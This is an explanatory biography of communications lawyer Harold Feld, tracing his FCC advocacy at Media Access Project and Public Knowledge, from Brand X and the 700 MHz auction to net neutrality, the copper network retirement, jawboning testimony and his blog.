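# The career of Harold Feld, telecom lawyer at Media Access Project and Public Knowledge

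## Who is Harold Feld, and what did he do at Media Access Project?

Harold Feld is an American communications lawyer. Since 1999 he has represented public interest groups before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent US agency that regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and the non-federal use of radio frequencies. He worked at Media Access Project, a small non-profit law firm in Washington, until 2009, when he moved to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, where he became senior vice president.

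Harold Feld's career as a telecom lawyer matters to debates on digital platforms and artificial intelligence because those debates keep returning to an old question in telecom law, whether Congress should give one agency standing powers over an industry or leave that industry to courts and general law. Feld favors giving an agency those powers. Writing on the group blog Wetmachine (2023), he argues that existing antitrust and consumer protection law is not enough for online platforms and that they need their own regulation. He came to that view after years of practice before an agency of this kind.

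### How the FCC works

The FCC draws its powers from the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress heavily amended in 1996. To make a rule, the agency publishes a proposal and takes comments from anyone, and then its commissioners vote on an order. Outsiders can also start a proceeding by petitioning for a rule, asking for a declaratory ruling on what the law already requires, or filing a complaint against a company. The losing side can challenge the order in a federal appeals court by arguing that the agency lacked the power to act or gave bad reasons. Two or three lawyers can do all of this, so even a tiny firm could cause trouble for AT&T.

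The FCC's power over a service depends on which part of the Act covers it. Title II covers "telecommunications services", and ordinary telephone service is the standard example. The Act defines telecommunications as carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user picks, without changing its form or content. A company that sells this to the public for a fee is a common carrier and has heavy duties. Goldstein, Howe and colleagues (2005), in *Brief for Respondents EarthLink, Inc., Brand X Internet Services*, list the main ones as serving on reasonable request, not discriminating, interconnecting with other networks, and paying into the fund that keeps telephone service affordable. The FCC may waive such duties only if it finds that they aren't needed to prevent unjust practices or protect consumers, and that a waiver serves the public interest.

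"Information services", such as e-mail or web hosting, fall under Title I. The law firm WilmerHale calls the FCC's power there a "catch-all jurisdiction", but that power is limited. The agency has to rely on ancillary authority, which lets it act on matters related to those it expressly regulates if it needs to do so to carry out an express duty.

Internet access is hard to categorize because a subscriber gets both a line and some services that run over it. That difficulty is central to two of the three proceedings below.

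### Training

Feld graduated from Princeton in 1989 and from Boston University's law school in 1993, both times magna cum laude. Those dates come from the biography on Media Access Project's website, which the blogger mabfan (2005) copied into a post introducing Feld.

One of Feld's law teachers was Clark Byse, co-author of a standard textbook on administrative law, the law that governs agencies like the FCC. *Clark Byce, Harvard Law Royall Professor of Law Emeritus*, a personal journal entry by osewalrus, who is evidently Feld, says that Byse taught him first-year contracts but had stopped teaching administrative law by the following year, so Feld did not take that course with him. Byse's recommendation helped Feld get his first summer job, in the university's legal office.

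The teacher Feld credits most is Robert Seidman, a family friend who ran a clinic on drafting legislation with his wife, Ann. The Seidmans had helped Ghana's new government build its institutions after independence, and they spent their careers studying why well-meant laws fail. Feld took the clinic as a student and stayed on as an editor. In Wetmachine's *Appreciation* (2014), written after Seidman's death, he describes what he learned there. Seidman taught that laws work by changing how people behave, so a drafter has to find out why people behave as they do now, and has to gather evidence because the accepted explanation may be wrong. A statute that just commands a result will nearly always fail and may do harm. Seidman also taught his students to look for the points where compliance repeatedly breaks down, on the theory that nobody can tell why people obey a law but one can usually tell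 why they don't. Feld wrote that he used these tools "pretty much every day". Eulogies can overstate a teacher's influence, but the method is easy to recognise in Feld's testimony on the 2008 spectrum auction.

After law school he clerked for a judge, but his biographies differ on which court. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Harold Feld* places him at the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the federal court that hears many of the challenges to FCC orders. Media Access Project's biography places him with Judge John M. Ferren of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the capital's local appeals court. The second version is more credible because it came from his employer while he worked there, names the judge, and matches the U.S. House of Representatives' 2013 *Harold Feld Bio*, which has "D.C. Court of Appeals".

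According to the same House biography, which gives no dates, he worked at the Department of Energy on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records, and the Privacy Act, which limits what agencies may do with records about individuals. He then practised communications, internet and energy law at Covington & Burling, a large Washington firm. Both jobs must fall between his graduation in 1993 and the summer of 1999. Media Access Project's biography adds that he co-chaired the Online Committee of the Federal Communications Bar Association and won a Burton Award for legal writing in 2000.

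Feld may also have worked with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. John Sundman, who started the group blog Wetmachine, recalled there that Feld talked about "his years working with ICANN" when they met at a science fiction convention in 2003. None of the employers' biographies mentions this work. Sundman's recollection, written ten years later, is weak evidence, and it leaves unclear what Feld did, for whom and when.

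### Media Access Project

Media Access Project, or MAP, began in 1973. It was a law firm that filed papers for clients such as Consumers Union and the Consumer Federation of America, but its money came from fundraising. It sometimes joined proceedings in its own name as well. Andrew Jay Schwartzman ran it from 1978, and the Benton Foundation's *Andrew Jay Schwartzman Leads Important New Public Interest Law Project* describes him as the "dean" of public interest lawyers in the field. In MAP's later years, Tyrone Brown, a former FCC commissioner, took over as president and Schwartzman stayed on as policy director, according to the Benton Foundation's *Media Access Project Announces New President Tyrone Brown*.

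Media Access Project (MAP) traditionally focused on broadcasting. TV Technology's *Media Access Project To Close* credits it with a central role in creating low-power FM, a class of licence for small local radio stations, and says it long opposed loosening the limits on how many media outlets one company may own. MAP was usually at odds with broadcasters, but it sided with them on free speech and helped them challenge the FCC's rules against indecency on air.

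MAP suspended operations on 1 May 2012. Schwartzman said in Next TV's *MAP Shuttering After Almost 40 Years* that it had run out of money. By then it had three full-time employees and one part-timer. Some communications lawyers were not sorry to see it close. CommLawBlog's *Public interest communications “law firm and advocacy organization” closes up shop* (2012) reported that some had seen a tough litigator and a voice for people who lacked one, while others had seen a "self-promoting buttinsky" with positions of doubtful validity.

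Feld joined MAP in August 1999 and was senior vice president by 2005. In December 2003 he started a personal blog, "Tales of the Sausage Factory". He left MAP around the turn of 2009. Next TV's *Harold Feld Named Legal Director For Public Knowledge* reports that MAP reorganized after he left and that Schwartzman took on more of the policy work, which suggests that policy had been a large part of Feld's job. The covers of MAP's filings support crediting Feld with only some of its work in those years, even though the office had few lawyers.

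### Brand X: a case he watched

In March 2002 the FCC ruled that internet access over cable was purely an information service, so cable companies, unlike telephone companies at the time, would not have to open their lines to rival internet providers. Several parties sued, including Brand X, a small California internet provider, and three consumer and advocacy groups represented by MAP.

The challengers argued that a cable company sells two products together, a fast line and extras like e-mail, and that the line is still telecommunications even when sold with the extras. Otherwise, they said, any carrier could escape regulation by adding e-mail. The FCC and the cable industry replied that customers buy one finished product. In October 2003 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with the challengers, and the government and the cable industry took the case to the Supreme Court.

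Feld's name isn't on any of the main MAP papers. Leanza and Schwartzman signed the *Opening Brief of Consumer Federation of America, Consumers Union* (2002), and the Ninth Circuit's *Brand X Internet Services v. FCC* (2003) lists the same two lawyers for MAP's clients. At the Supreme Court, Schwartzman is the only lawyer listed for MAP on the joint brief, and Thomas Goldstein argued the case.

Feld wrote an eyewitness report of the Supreme Court argument, *My Day With the Supremes*, on Wetmachine. He queued from 7.30 in the morning, ended up in the overflow lounge, and wrote the report from memory. He wrote as a partisan and called the challengers "us", but he captured the exchanges well. A lawyer for the cable side compared the law to one that regulates butter, when his clients were selling cakes. Told that cable service was different because it needs a domain name system to find an address,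 Justice Breyer answered that his telephone needs telephone numbers. Feld went home expecting "an even bigger win" than in the Ninth Circuit.

He was wrong. On 27 June 2005 the Court upheld the FCC by six votes to three, according to the *Summary of the Supreme Court's Decision in National Cable & Telecommunications Association* (2005). The majority included Breyer and O'Connor, two of the justices whose questions had encouraged him. It found the word "offer" in the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency's reading. Feld had recorded a warning in his own report, which notes that Breyer asked why the FCC could not rely on the fact that cable companies offer only the bundle, but he listed the question as "push back" that Goldstein had dealt with.

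The ruling closed off the Title II route for cable, and within weeks the FCC took telephone companies' broadband out of common carriage too. Most American homes now had at most two suppliers, neither of which had to carry a competitor. The consumer groups could either look for a third network or ask the FCC to police the two that existed.

### The 700 MHz auction

The third network was to use radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that the FCC licenses, auctions or opens to unlicensed use. Television stations were about to vacate a valuable stretch of it around 700 MHz, and in April 2007 six groups, including MAP, made three linked filings on how the FCC should auction it. MAP coordinated the filing on auction rules. In that filing, according to Free Press' *Save Our Spectrum Coalition Asks FCC To Create Wireless Broadband Competition* (2007), the groups asked the FCC to offer the spectrum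 at wholesale and to bar the telephone, cable and large wireless companies from bidding, or at least make them bid through separate affiliates.

By May the group had eight members and was filing as the Ad Hoc Public Interest Spectrum Coalition. Feld says in Wetmachine's *My Impossibly Long Field Guide for the 700 MHz Auction* that he thought up the name in a hurry. Free Press' *Consumer Groups Tell FCC that Spectrum Auction Should Create New Competition* (2007) lists the group's requests, which had grown to seven. The coalition wanted anonymous bidding, so that big companies could not signal to one another or work together against a newcomer. It wanted incumbents kept out, or else a bidding credit for new entrants. It asked for licences large enough to support a national network, a use-it-or-lose-it rule, and limits on deals between small-business bidders and the big companies. It wanted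 at least 30 MHz to carry a duty to sell wholesale access. It also wanted every winner to have to carry all traffic without favour and let customers attach any harmless device, as telephone companies had had to do since the FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision.

The FCC granted the parts of their request that burdened incumbents least. It adopted anonymous bidding and created a large 22 MHz licence block, the C Block, with bids allowed on packages of its licences. For that block only, the FCC (2007) required a platform "more open to devices" and applications. It refused to exclude anyone, cap holdings or require wholesale access, and it rejected the last requests for reconsideration in its 2013 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*.

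Feld testified before a House subcommittee on 15 April 2008, a few weeks after the bidding closed. His testimony is the fullest record of his thinking from the MAP years. In *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission*, Feld (2008) called the auction both the most successful in FCC history and perhaps the worst failure of communications policy in recent memory. It drew 214 bidders and raised over $19 billion, but about $16 billion of that came from AT&T and Verizon, already the two dominant carriers. No third broadband provider emerged, and the D Block, which was to support a shared network for police and fire services, found no buyer.

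His explanation applied Seidman's method to an auction. Feld accused neither company of misconduct. He argued that a licence was worth most to AT&T and Verizon because they already had networks and customers to use it, and because they gained by keeping it from a rival. Selling to the highest bidder would therefore favour incumbents, even if the regulator refused to "pick winners". The statute barred the FCC from weighing revenue when deciding what served the public, but in Feld's view fear of losing revenue had shaped every decision. He wanted the FCC to cap what incumbents could hold and put a wholesale duty on the D Block when it offered the block again, even though this meant accepting less money.

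He also admitted that the large C Block and package bidding, both of which his coalition had supported, ended up favouring the incumbents. Google and the satellite company EchoStar had said that a licence with national reach would tempt them to bid. But EchoStar never bid on the block, and Google bid only enough to meet the reserve price, which kept the openness condition in place.

Feld spent much of the testimony arguing with AT&T over that condition. Analysts compare licences by price per megahertz per person covered. On that measure, AT&T had paid $2.68 for its B Block licences and Verizon $0.76 for the C Block. AT&T attributed the gap to the openness rule, which it said had kept it away from the C Block. Feld gave three answers.

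The first was that AT&T had in fact bid on two of the C Block's regional licences and lost. His appendix lists it among 26 bidders. The second was that the average was misleading. The C Block included Alaska, the Pacific and large sparsely populated areas, whereas B Block buyers could choose the cities they wanted, and the C Block region that AT&T had most wanted sold for $2.36. He added that the way the FCC displayed the bids had made the block look inactive. Google's bid on a package of eight regions hid the bidding on single regions until Qualcomm broke the package in round 26, and Verizon then took the licences within four rounds.

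In his last answer, Feld argued that if a closed network really was worth almost $2 more per megahertz per person, as AT&T claimed, the company must expect to recover that money from subscribers. He said this justified opening every network.

The first two points seriously weaken AT&T's story but don't disprove it. A losing bid shows that AT&T would accept the condition at some price, but not how much more it would have bid without the condition. The third point is a good argument in the alternative, but making it means conceding that openness might cost the Treasury billions, which is exactly what members of Congress feared.

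Feld told the subcommittee it was too soon to blame anyone over the D Block, including Cyren Call, the firm advising public safety agencies, even though he had helped bring about an investigation into its conduct. Congress later gave the block to public safety outright.

### Comcast and BitTorrent

The other approach was to police existing networks through net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favour lawful traffic for their own reasons. In August 2005, the FCC freed telephone companies' broadband from common carriage. The same day, it issued an Internet Policy Statement with four principles, including that consumers may use the lawful content and applications of their choice. The FCC promised to act against violations, but it was unclear whether it could, because a policy statement is not a rule and broadband was now under Title I.

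In the summer of 2007, customers of Comcast, the country's second-largest broadband provider, noticed that their BitTorrent uploads kept failing. BitTorrent is a method of sharing large files in which each user's computer downloads pieces from many others and passes pieces on. The Associated Press ran tests that October and found that Comcast was forging "reset packets." One computer sends another a reset packet to end the connection when the two have lost track of each other. Each customer's computer and the one it was connected to received a forged packet that appeared to come from the other, and they dropped the connection.

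On 1 November 2007 Free Press, a media reform group, and Public Knowledge filed a complaint against Comcast. The cover of *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (Ammori, Scott and colleagues, 2007) lists Feld as one of three MAP lawyers, with Schwartzman and Parul Desai, below Marvin Ammori and Ben Scott of Free Press. The same five names are on a companion request, *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (Ammori, Scott and colleagues, 2007), in which MAP was itself a petitioner. The documents show only that Feld was one of the team. There is no record of who drafted what, except that Free Press' *FCC Pressed to Stop Comcast's Internet Blocking* describes Ammori as co-author of the complaint.

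The complaint accused Comcast of violating the Policy Statement and deceiving its customers by denying the practice outright in August and September. The groups wanted an immediate injunction, then a permanent one, and the maximum fines. The petition asked for a general ruling that any provider that deliberately degrades a particular application violates the Policy Statement.

Comcast kept changing its defence. It first said it throttled nothing, then said it delayed some uploads, but only when a neighbourhood's network was congested. One customer tested his line and found that about 40 per cent of his BitTorrent uploads were reset regardless of the time of day, and in July 2008 Comcast conceded that the resets had nothing to do with congestion. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), which recounts this history, also points to a motive: video over BitTorrent competed with Comcast's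 own video on demand.

The FCC's commissioners ruled three to two against Comcast on 1 August 2008. They gave the company 30 days to disclose what it had been doing and until the end of the year to stop, but did not fine it. The complainants got most of what they had asked for. The ruling was the first time the FCC had enforced net neutrality against a large provider after a contested case.

The FCC's order against Comcast did not last, because Brand X had left the agency's authority open to challenge. Comcast had argued throughout that the FCC had no power over how it ran a Title I service. Ammori had answered in *Jurisdictional Memorandum #1* that ancillary authority was enough. When Comcast appealed, the consumer groups joined the case to defend the order. Feld had changed employers by then, and the cover of *Brief for Intervenors Free Press, Public Knowledge, Open Internet Coalition,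 Consumers Union*, by Ammori, Riley and colleagues, lists him as a counsel of record for Public Knowledge, with Schwartzman still signing for MAP. In April 2010 the D.C. Circuit threw the order out. The judges held that the FCC had failed to tie its action to any duty that Congress had expressly given it, though they did not defend what Comcast had done. Feld later wrote on Wetmachine that Title II mattered to him even more as a source of authority than as a ban on discrimination.

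## What has he done at Public Knowledge since 2009?

Public Knowledge is a Washington advocacy group that works on copyright, telecommunications and the internet. Gigi Sohn, its president and co-founder, had known Feld for more than a decade when she hired him as legal director in early 2009. In Public Knowledge's announcement, she said he would be its lead attorney before the FCC and in the courts, and would train its younger lawyers. He would also remain lead attorney for the spectrum coalition he had worked with at MAP. The hire immediately gave the group an experienced FCC practice.

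Feld stopped running the legal team a few years later, when he became senior vice president in a reorganisation and his deputy, Sherwin Siy, took charge of the lawyers, according to Eggerton's *Public Knowledge Elevates Feld to SVP*. This happened no later than 2012, because the group was also planning to open an institute that autumn, and Feld's U.S. House of Representatives biography from February 2013 already gives the new title. Public Knowledge's *Our Team*, a staff list with a 2026 copyright date, still lists him as senior vice president, with John Bergmayer as legal director. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team* that the group was expanding its broadband staff in October 2026 to push for affordable service and stronger consumer protections.

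### Shutting down the telephone network

From 2012 Feld worked on the phone network's transition to internet technology. Phone companies wanted to stop maintaining the old network, in which a copper wire runs from each home to a local exchange, and to carry calls as internet data over fibre, cable or wireless links. AT&T asked the FCC that November to let it run trials.

Calls sound much the same after the switch, so users may not notice what they could lose. The exchange powers a copper line, so a plain handset works in a blackout. The new equipment needs household current or a battery. Many burglar alarms, medical alert buttons, fax machines and card readers depend on copper and may fail on the replacement. Customers also stood to lose legal protection. A phone company needs the FCC's permission before it abandons a Title II service, and nobody had settled whether internet-based calling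 was one.

Fire Island, a strip of beach communities off Long Island, became the test case. Hurricane Sandy wrecked many of its copper phone lines in October 2012, and Verizon decided not to rebuild those on the western part of the island. It offered residents Voice Link, a box that plugs into a home's phone wiring and sends calls over the mobile network. Voice Link could not provide internet access or handle faxes, and it didn't work with many alarms and medical monitors.

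In June 2013 Verizon asked the FCC for permission to end copper service on Fire Island. Between 3 June and 10 September, Feld published eight posts on Wetmachine touching on Voice Link, Verizon's wireless replacement, and Verizon responded to the first within a day. His last post in the series reported that Verizon was bringing its fibre service to the island. Residents and New York's attorney general had also fought the plan, so Feld can take only part of the credit.

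Phone companies kept claiming that wireless was as good as a wire for everyone, and dismissed Fire Island as an anecdote. Feld replied on Wetmachine in 2014 that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. One counterexample does refute a claim about "everyone", but a regulator writing a national rule also needs to know how many places are like Fire Island.

In July 2016 the FCC adopted a test for companies that wanted quick approval to drop an old phone service. The replacement had to perform about as well as the old service, meet existing standards for emergency calls, network security and access for disabled people, and work with a list of devices that customers still relied on, such as alarms and medical monitors. Feld thought the test was reasonable. He told his readers that even the phone companies had reason to negotiate with local communities, since a botched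 switch would set off another Fire Island. Ajit Pai, who became FCC chairman in 2017, loosened the rules within two years.

### Who has power over broadband?

Once calls travel as internet data, the FCC's power over the phone network depends on its power over the internet, which its 2010 court loss to Comcast had left in doubt. The agency wrote new net neutrality rules without relying on Title II, and the D.C. Circuit struck down most of them in January 2014. The judges did accept that Section 706 of the 1996 telecommunications law, which tells the FCC to encourage broadband deployment, gave the agency some power.

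Feld argued on a podcast from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports community-owned networks, that the FCC could now override state laws that stop cities from building their own networks. The FCC tried this in February 2015, with Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Wilson, North Carolina, as test cases. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled against the FCC in August 2016, holding that states decide what their own cities may do.

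On 26 February 2015 the FCC voted 3-2 to classify broadband as a Title II service, ban blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes, and waive many of the heavier common carrier duties. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016. Under Pai, the FCC voted to repeal it in December 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018. Feld argued in February 2018 that states could pass their own net neutrality laws. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but threw out the FCC's blanket ban on such laws. A new FCC majority restored Title II classification in April 2024, but the Sixth Circuit struck down that order on 2 January 2025.

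The D.C. Circuit could approve opposite answers because *Brand X* had let each new FCC choose for itself. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. The Sixth Circuit therefore read the definitions for itself. It held that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, and a new FCC majority can't reverse that holding simply by voting.

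Feld lost both a rule against slowing Netflix and the broader authority that Title II gave the agency. His emphasis on that authority makes sense after Fire Island. A ban on discrimination deals with one known abuse, while Title II also lets the agency act when a provider sells customers' data or leaves a town without service after a storm. He called one of his 2014 posts "Reliability Rather Than Rainbows", and after Hurricane Michael in 2018 he cited the storm as a warning against total deregulation of telecoms.

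But Pai and the broadband industry feared the breadth that Feld valued. They argued that Title II deters investment because it could let a future FCC control prices or force companies to share their lines. That risk matters even if today's FCC promises restraint, because a network takes many years to pay for itself. Feld answered that the FCC could easily waive the duties it didn't want. In June 2017 he also cited the cable industry's own trade association as evidence that the market was doing well under Title II.

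The waiver argument is weaker than he made it sound, since a later commission can withdraw a waiver. The investment evidence doesn't clearly support either side, because Title II covered broadband for only about three years, and spending in those years also depended on mergers and on how far along each company was in its upgrades.

A court accepted his opponents' other argument, that Title II classification exceeds the statute, and Feld had underestimated one version of it. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, holding that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. That July, Feld argued that the ruling did not affect net neutrality. In August 2024 the Sixth Circuit relied on the same doctrine when it suspended that year's order, although its final decision rested on the statute's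 definitions alone.

### Advisory committees

Feld has also sat on three federal advisory bodies, according to an undated biography on ICANN's website. Such bodies make recommendations that agencies are free to ignore. The Commerce Department's spectrum committee advises on the frequencies that federal agencies use, including how to share them with private users. The FCC's communications security council advises on network security and reliability, and on emergency calls. The biography lists him as a current member of the council and a past member of the other two bodies.

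Feld was appointed to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) subcommittee on public alerts, which advises on the system that sends disaster warnings to phones and broadcasters. He wrote on Wetmachine that officials in the Obama administration asked him to apply as a consumer and privacy advocate, but his appointment did not go through until 2017.

In September 2018 FEMA planned the first national test of the "Presidential Level Alert", which phone users can't turn off. Many people feared that President Trump would use it for propaganda. Feld, no admirer of Trump, told them to calm down. He explained that Congress had barred opt-outs in 2006 and that a 2015 law limited the system to disasters, terrorism and other threats to public safety.

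### Testimony on government pressure

By 2025 he was much less relaxed about presidential power. On 29 October he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "jawboning", officials' use of informal pressure to make private companies suppress speech. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was mainly concerned with the Biden administration's pressure on technology companies, but *Testimony of Harold Feld* (2025) is mostly about the Trump administration and Brendan Carr, its FCC chairman.

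For Feld, an official crosses from persuasion into coercion when two conditions are met. The official must make a credible threat because of a viewpoint that someone expressed or refused to express, and the target must either change its behaviour or suffer consequences that trace back to the threat. Credibility depends on whether the official has the power to carry out the threat and whether people expect him to. An agency that departs from its own precedent makes its threats more credible.

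He drew the test from two 2024 Supreme Court cases. In *Vullo*, a New York insurance regulator had pressured companies that did business with the National Rifle Association. In *Murthy*, federal officials had urged social media companies to remove posts about Covid and elections. Feld told the senators that the Court found coercion in the first case and none in the second, which overstates both rulings. The Court held in *Vullo* only that the association's allegations, if true, would amount to coercion. It dismissed *Murthy* because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, as Feld more or less acknowledges in a footnote. His test is a sensible reading of the two cases, but the Court hasn't adopted it in that form.

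Feld then compared Pai and Carr, who both chaired the FCC under Trump. Pai did nothing when Trump demanded in his first term that NBC lose its licence. Carr began his chairmanship by reviving complaints against ABC, NBC and CBS that his predecessor had dismissed, although nobody had petitioned him to. Feld also cited the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to Skydance. The FCC held the deal for months, during which CBS settled a lawsuit by Trump and cancelled a talk show whose host had mocked the settlement, and Skydance promised the FCC more varied viewpoints. By Feld's account, the FCC approved the sale within hours of Carr's denial that any of this was a condition.

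His clearest example was the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. After Kimmel's remarks about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said that companies could act "the easy way or the hard way". Three large station owners dropped the show within hours, and ABC suspended it. Two of the three were planning a merger that needed the FCC's approval. Kimmel returned after viewers cancelled subscriptions to Disney's streaming services. Feld argued that media consolidation had made the pressure more effective, because Carr needed to frighten only a few executives. He asked Congress for tighter ownership limits and closer oversight of the FCC.

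The Kimmel case fits Feld's test easily, but his argument about Congress is less convincing. He argued that a threat to legislate can never be censorship, since no single politician can pass a law. But a committee chairman can investigate a company on his own, and elsewhere in the testimony Feld counted the power to investigate as coercive when the executive branch holds it. He left open whether YouTube was coerced when it decided to let some banned users start new channels, a decision for which Representative Jim Jordan had claimed credit.

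He also asked Congress to restore non-discrimination for broadband, because providers could now favour content the administration liked. He did not ask for Title II by name. He said the principle had support in both parties, even though they disagreed about the legal framework.

### The Fox 29 licence

In a footnote, Feld complained about a case that Carr had *not* revived. In July 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, a volunteer group, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of Fox 29, Fox's television station in Philadelphia. The group objected to Fox News, a cable channel that has the same parent company but needs no broadcast licence, rather than to the station's own broadcasts. Dominion, a maker of voting machines, had sued Fox for defamation over claims that its machines helped steal the 2020 election, and the judge found the claims false before Fox settled.

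Feld published a long guide to the challenge on Wetmachine that August. He explained that the Communications Act requires the FCC to consider an applicant's character, and that the agency's policy since 1986 covers some conduct outside the station. If the FCC found a serious factual dispute, it would send the case to an administrative law judge for a trial-like hearing. Even if it ruled against Fox, the FCC could let it keep the licence and impose a lesser penalty or keep the Murdoch family away from the station. Feld called the claim novel and "not frivolous", but thought it extremely unlikely to succeed. He disclosed that he was a friend of Preston Padden, a former Fox lobbyist who backed the challenge, and that he hoped for a hearing partly because it would be fun.

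Fox invoked the First Amendment and argued that the challenge would put the FCC on a "collision course" with content regulation, Next TV's *Fox to FCC* reported. Feld argued that nobody has a First Amendment right to a broadcast licence, according to extracts the challengers collected in *A Medium Length Summary Of Harold Feld's 'Insanely Long Field Guide'*. He said the FCC would be relying on a court's finding about false statements, whatever it thought of Fox's opinions, and he saw no constitutional problem as long as the agency followed its character policy and precedent.

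Feld's guide and testimony together suggest that someone can sympathise with this challenge and still object when the FCC threatens broadcasters, though he wrote the guide before Carr became chairman and did not take up the question in his testimony. A private group brought the Fox case through the ordinary renewal process, on the strength of a court's finding, whereas Carr threatened Disney on a podcast over a comedian's remarks. Feld's footnote doesn't depend on the challenge having merit, either. He objects that the FCC dismissed four cases together and Carr revived only the three against networks that Trump disliked.

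The positions are consistent but in tension. Under Feld's test, a departure from precedent is a warning sign, and he admitted that no binding precedent settled the Fox case. He also told the Senate that the FCC had traditionally taken care not to influence content. Taking away a station's licence because of what a sister channel broadcast would make every owner more careful about its news, even if the FCC acted only on proven falsehoods.

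The challengers appealed to the full commission in February 2025 and got no decision. In July 2026 they asked the D.C. Circuit to order the FCC to rule, since they can't challenge the dismissal in court until it does. Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License* reports that the FCC denied delaying the review and urged the judges to reject the request. The group replied on 19 November that a one-sentence order would be enough, according to Media and Democracy Project's *FCC Fox Action*. Courts seldom grant such requests. Law360's *D.C. Circ. Denies Bid To Force FCC Action On News Policy* reports that the same court had refused to make the FCC answer a petition against its policy on news distortion because the petitioners had not shown that they lacked another remedy.

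Meanwhile, the FCC opened an early review of eight ABC station licences, one of them also in Philadelphia. The agency cites a discrimination investigation of Disney, ABC's parent company, and denies that this is a pretext for retaliation (Law360, *FCC Denies Retaliatory Pretext In ABC License Renewal Probe*). Disney says the agency spent 18 months looking for a pretext, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and the FCC last revoked a television licence in 1987. If the FCC had ruled against Fox in 2023, Carr would now have a recent precedent for holding a parent company's conduct elsewhere against its stations.

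## What is "Tales of the Sausage Factory", and what did it achieve?

Feld has written about telecom policy on his blog, "Tales of the Sausage Factory", since 2003. That January he spoke at Arisia, a science fiction convention in Boston, and attended another panel, where he thought John Sundman, a self-published novelist, was the only speaker making any sense. Sundman had thought the same of Feld. Some months later Sundman asked him to write for a new group site, Wetmachine, but said he didn't really know what Feld would have to do. The first post went up on 10 December 2003, as Feld (2013) recalled in *Ten Years Of Tales of the Sausage Factory*.

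The name comes from an old joke, credited to Bismarck and Mark Twain among others, that people who like sausages or respect the law shouldn't watch either being made. Wetmachine had other writers, whose interests ranged from software engineering to DNA, and Sundman was sometimes annoyed when people took it for "Harold's Blog". However, every post in Wetmachine's archive from 2017 to 2023 is by Feld.

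### Writing for the second-year student

Feld first tried to cover the FCC's work comprehensively, but the posts were too long and too technical for most people. He settled on what he calls the "201 level", after the number American colleges often give a second course. Many sites explained why people should care about an issue, and specialists had research papers. Feld wrote for readers who knew the basics and wanted something in between, with the important links in one place. He blogged about anything he had to explain three times.

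On the blog, Feld was glad to drop the formality that pleadings and op-eds require. He describes his natural voice as "mostly snarky", and he rarely worried about spelling or grammar. He calls his longest posts "Insanely Long Field Guides". The first, in 2007, covered the 700 MHz auction, and later ones covered cable boxes, a dispute between the FCC and the FAA over 5G, and the Fox 29 licence.

By his own count, Feld wrote over 100 posts a year from 2006 to 2009. The archive lists 33 posts for 2018, about half that many for each of the next two years, five to eight a year from 2021 to 2023, one for 2024, and none after that. The list is undated and may be incomplete.

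In December 2023, Feld explained the decline in a Wetmachine post marking the blog's twentieth anniversary. Blogging had gone out of fashion, and he had moved much of his commentary to social media, then cut back there after Elon Musk took over Twitter. He was also publishing elsewhere, but mostly he had run out of time. He could no longer write in the small hours while his household slept, as he used to. He usually had half a dozen drafts going and deleted most of them because events had overtaken them or they needed too much work. He said he would still try to post a few times a year.

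### The market for privacy lemons

A post from 15 February 2019 illustrates the method. Congress was discussing privacy bills after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In the post, Feld linked to his white paper setting out principles for privacy legislation. He opposed a federal law that would only write existing practice into statute while preempting state laws.

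Feld's *The Market for Privacy Lemons* attacks one argument against regulation: if people valued privacy, companies would sell it to them, but few companies do, so people must not value it much.

His answer comes from the economist George Akerlof, who studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are lemons. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, and owners would accept $8,000 and $3,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, all of them would sell. They can't, so a sensible buyer offers at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars turn that down. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000 or less. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers would pay more for them than their owners would accept.

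The collapse depends on the share of good cars. In this example, if more than two-thirds of the cars were good, the average would rise above $8,000 and good cars would keep selling. In Feld's milder version, both kinds stay on the market. Dealers can spot a good car but can't convince a buyer that it is good, so they pay its owner too little, and owners tend to wait until a car is failing before they sell it.

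The same arithmetic applies to privacy. Suppose someone would pay $5 a month for an e-mail service that kept her data to itself, but she believes only one such promise in five, so she'll pay only $1. If keeping the promise costs the company $3 a month in lost advertising, the honest service fails. An economist would then wrongly conclude from the sales figures that she doesn't think privacy is worth $3.

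Feld thinks a company's privacy practices are harder to judge than a used car. A bad car usually breaks down soon after the sale, but a customer may never find out what a company did with her data. Privacy policies are long, and companies word them loosely enough to permit almost anything. His example is a light bulb whose terms allow it to spy on its owner. A company that behaves well today can also change its policy, be sold or go bankrupt, and a bankruptcy court may then sell the data.

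He was not the first to make this argument. The privacy researcher Arvind Narayanan had already made it when Technology Liberation Front's *The Quest to Find Privacy Market Failure* (2011) replied that functioning free markets discover what consumers want better than any other arrangement. That reply assumes the privacy market functions, which is the point in dispute.

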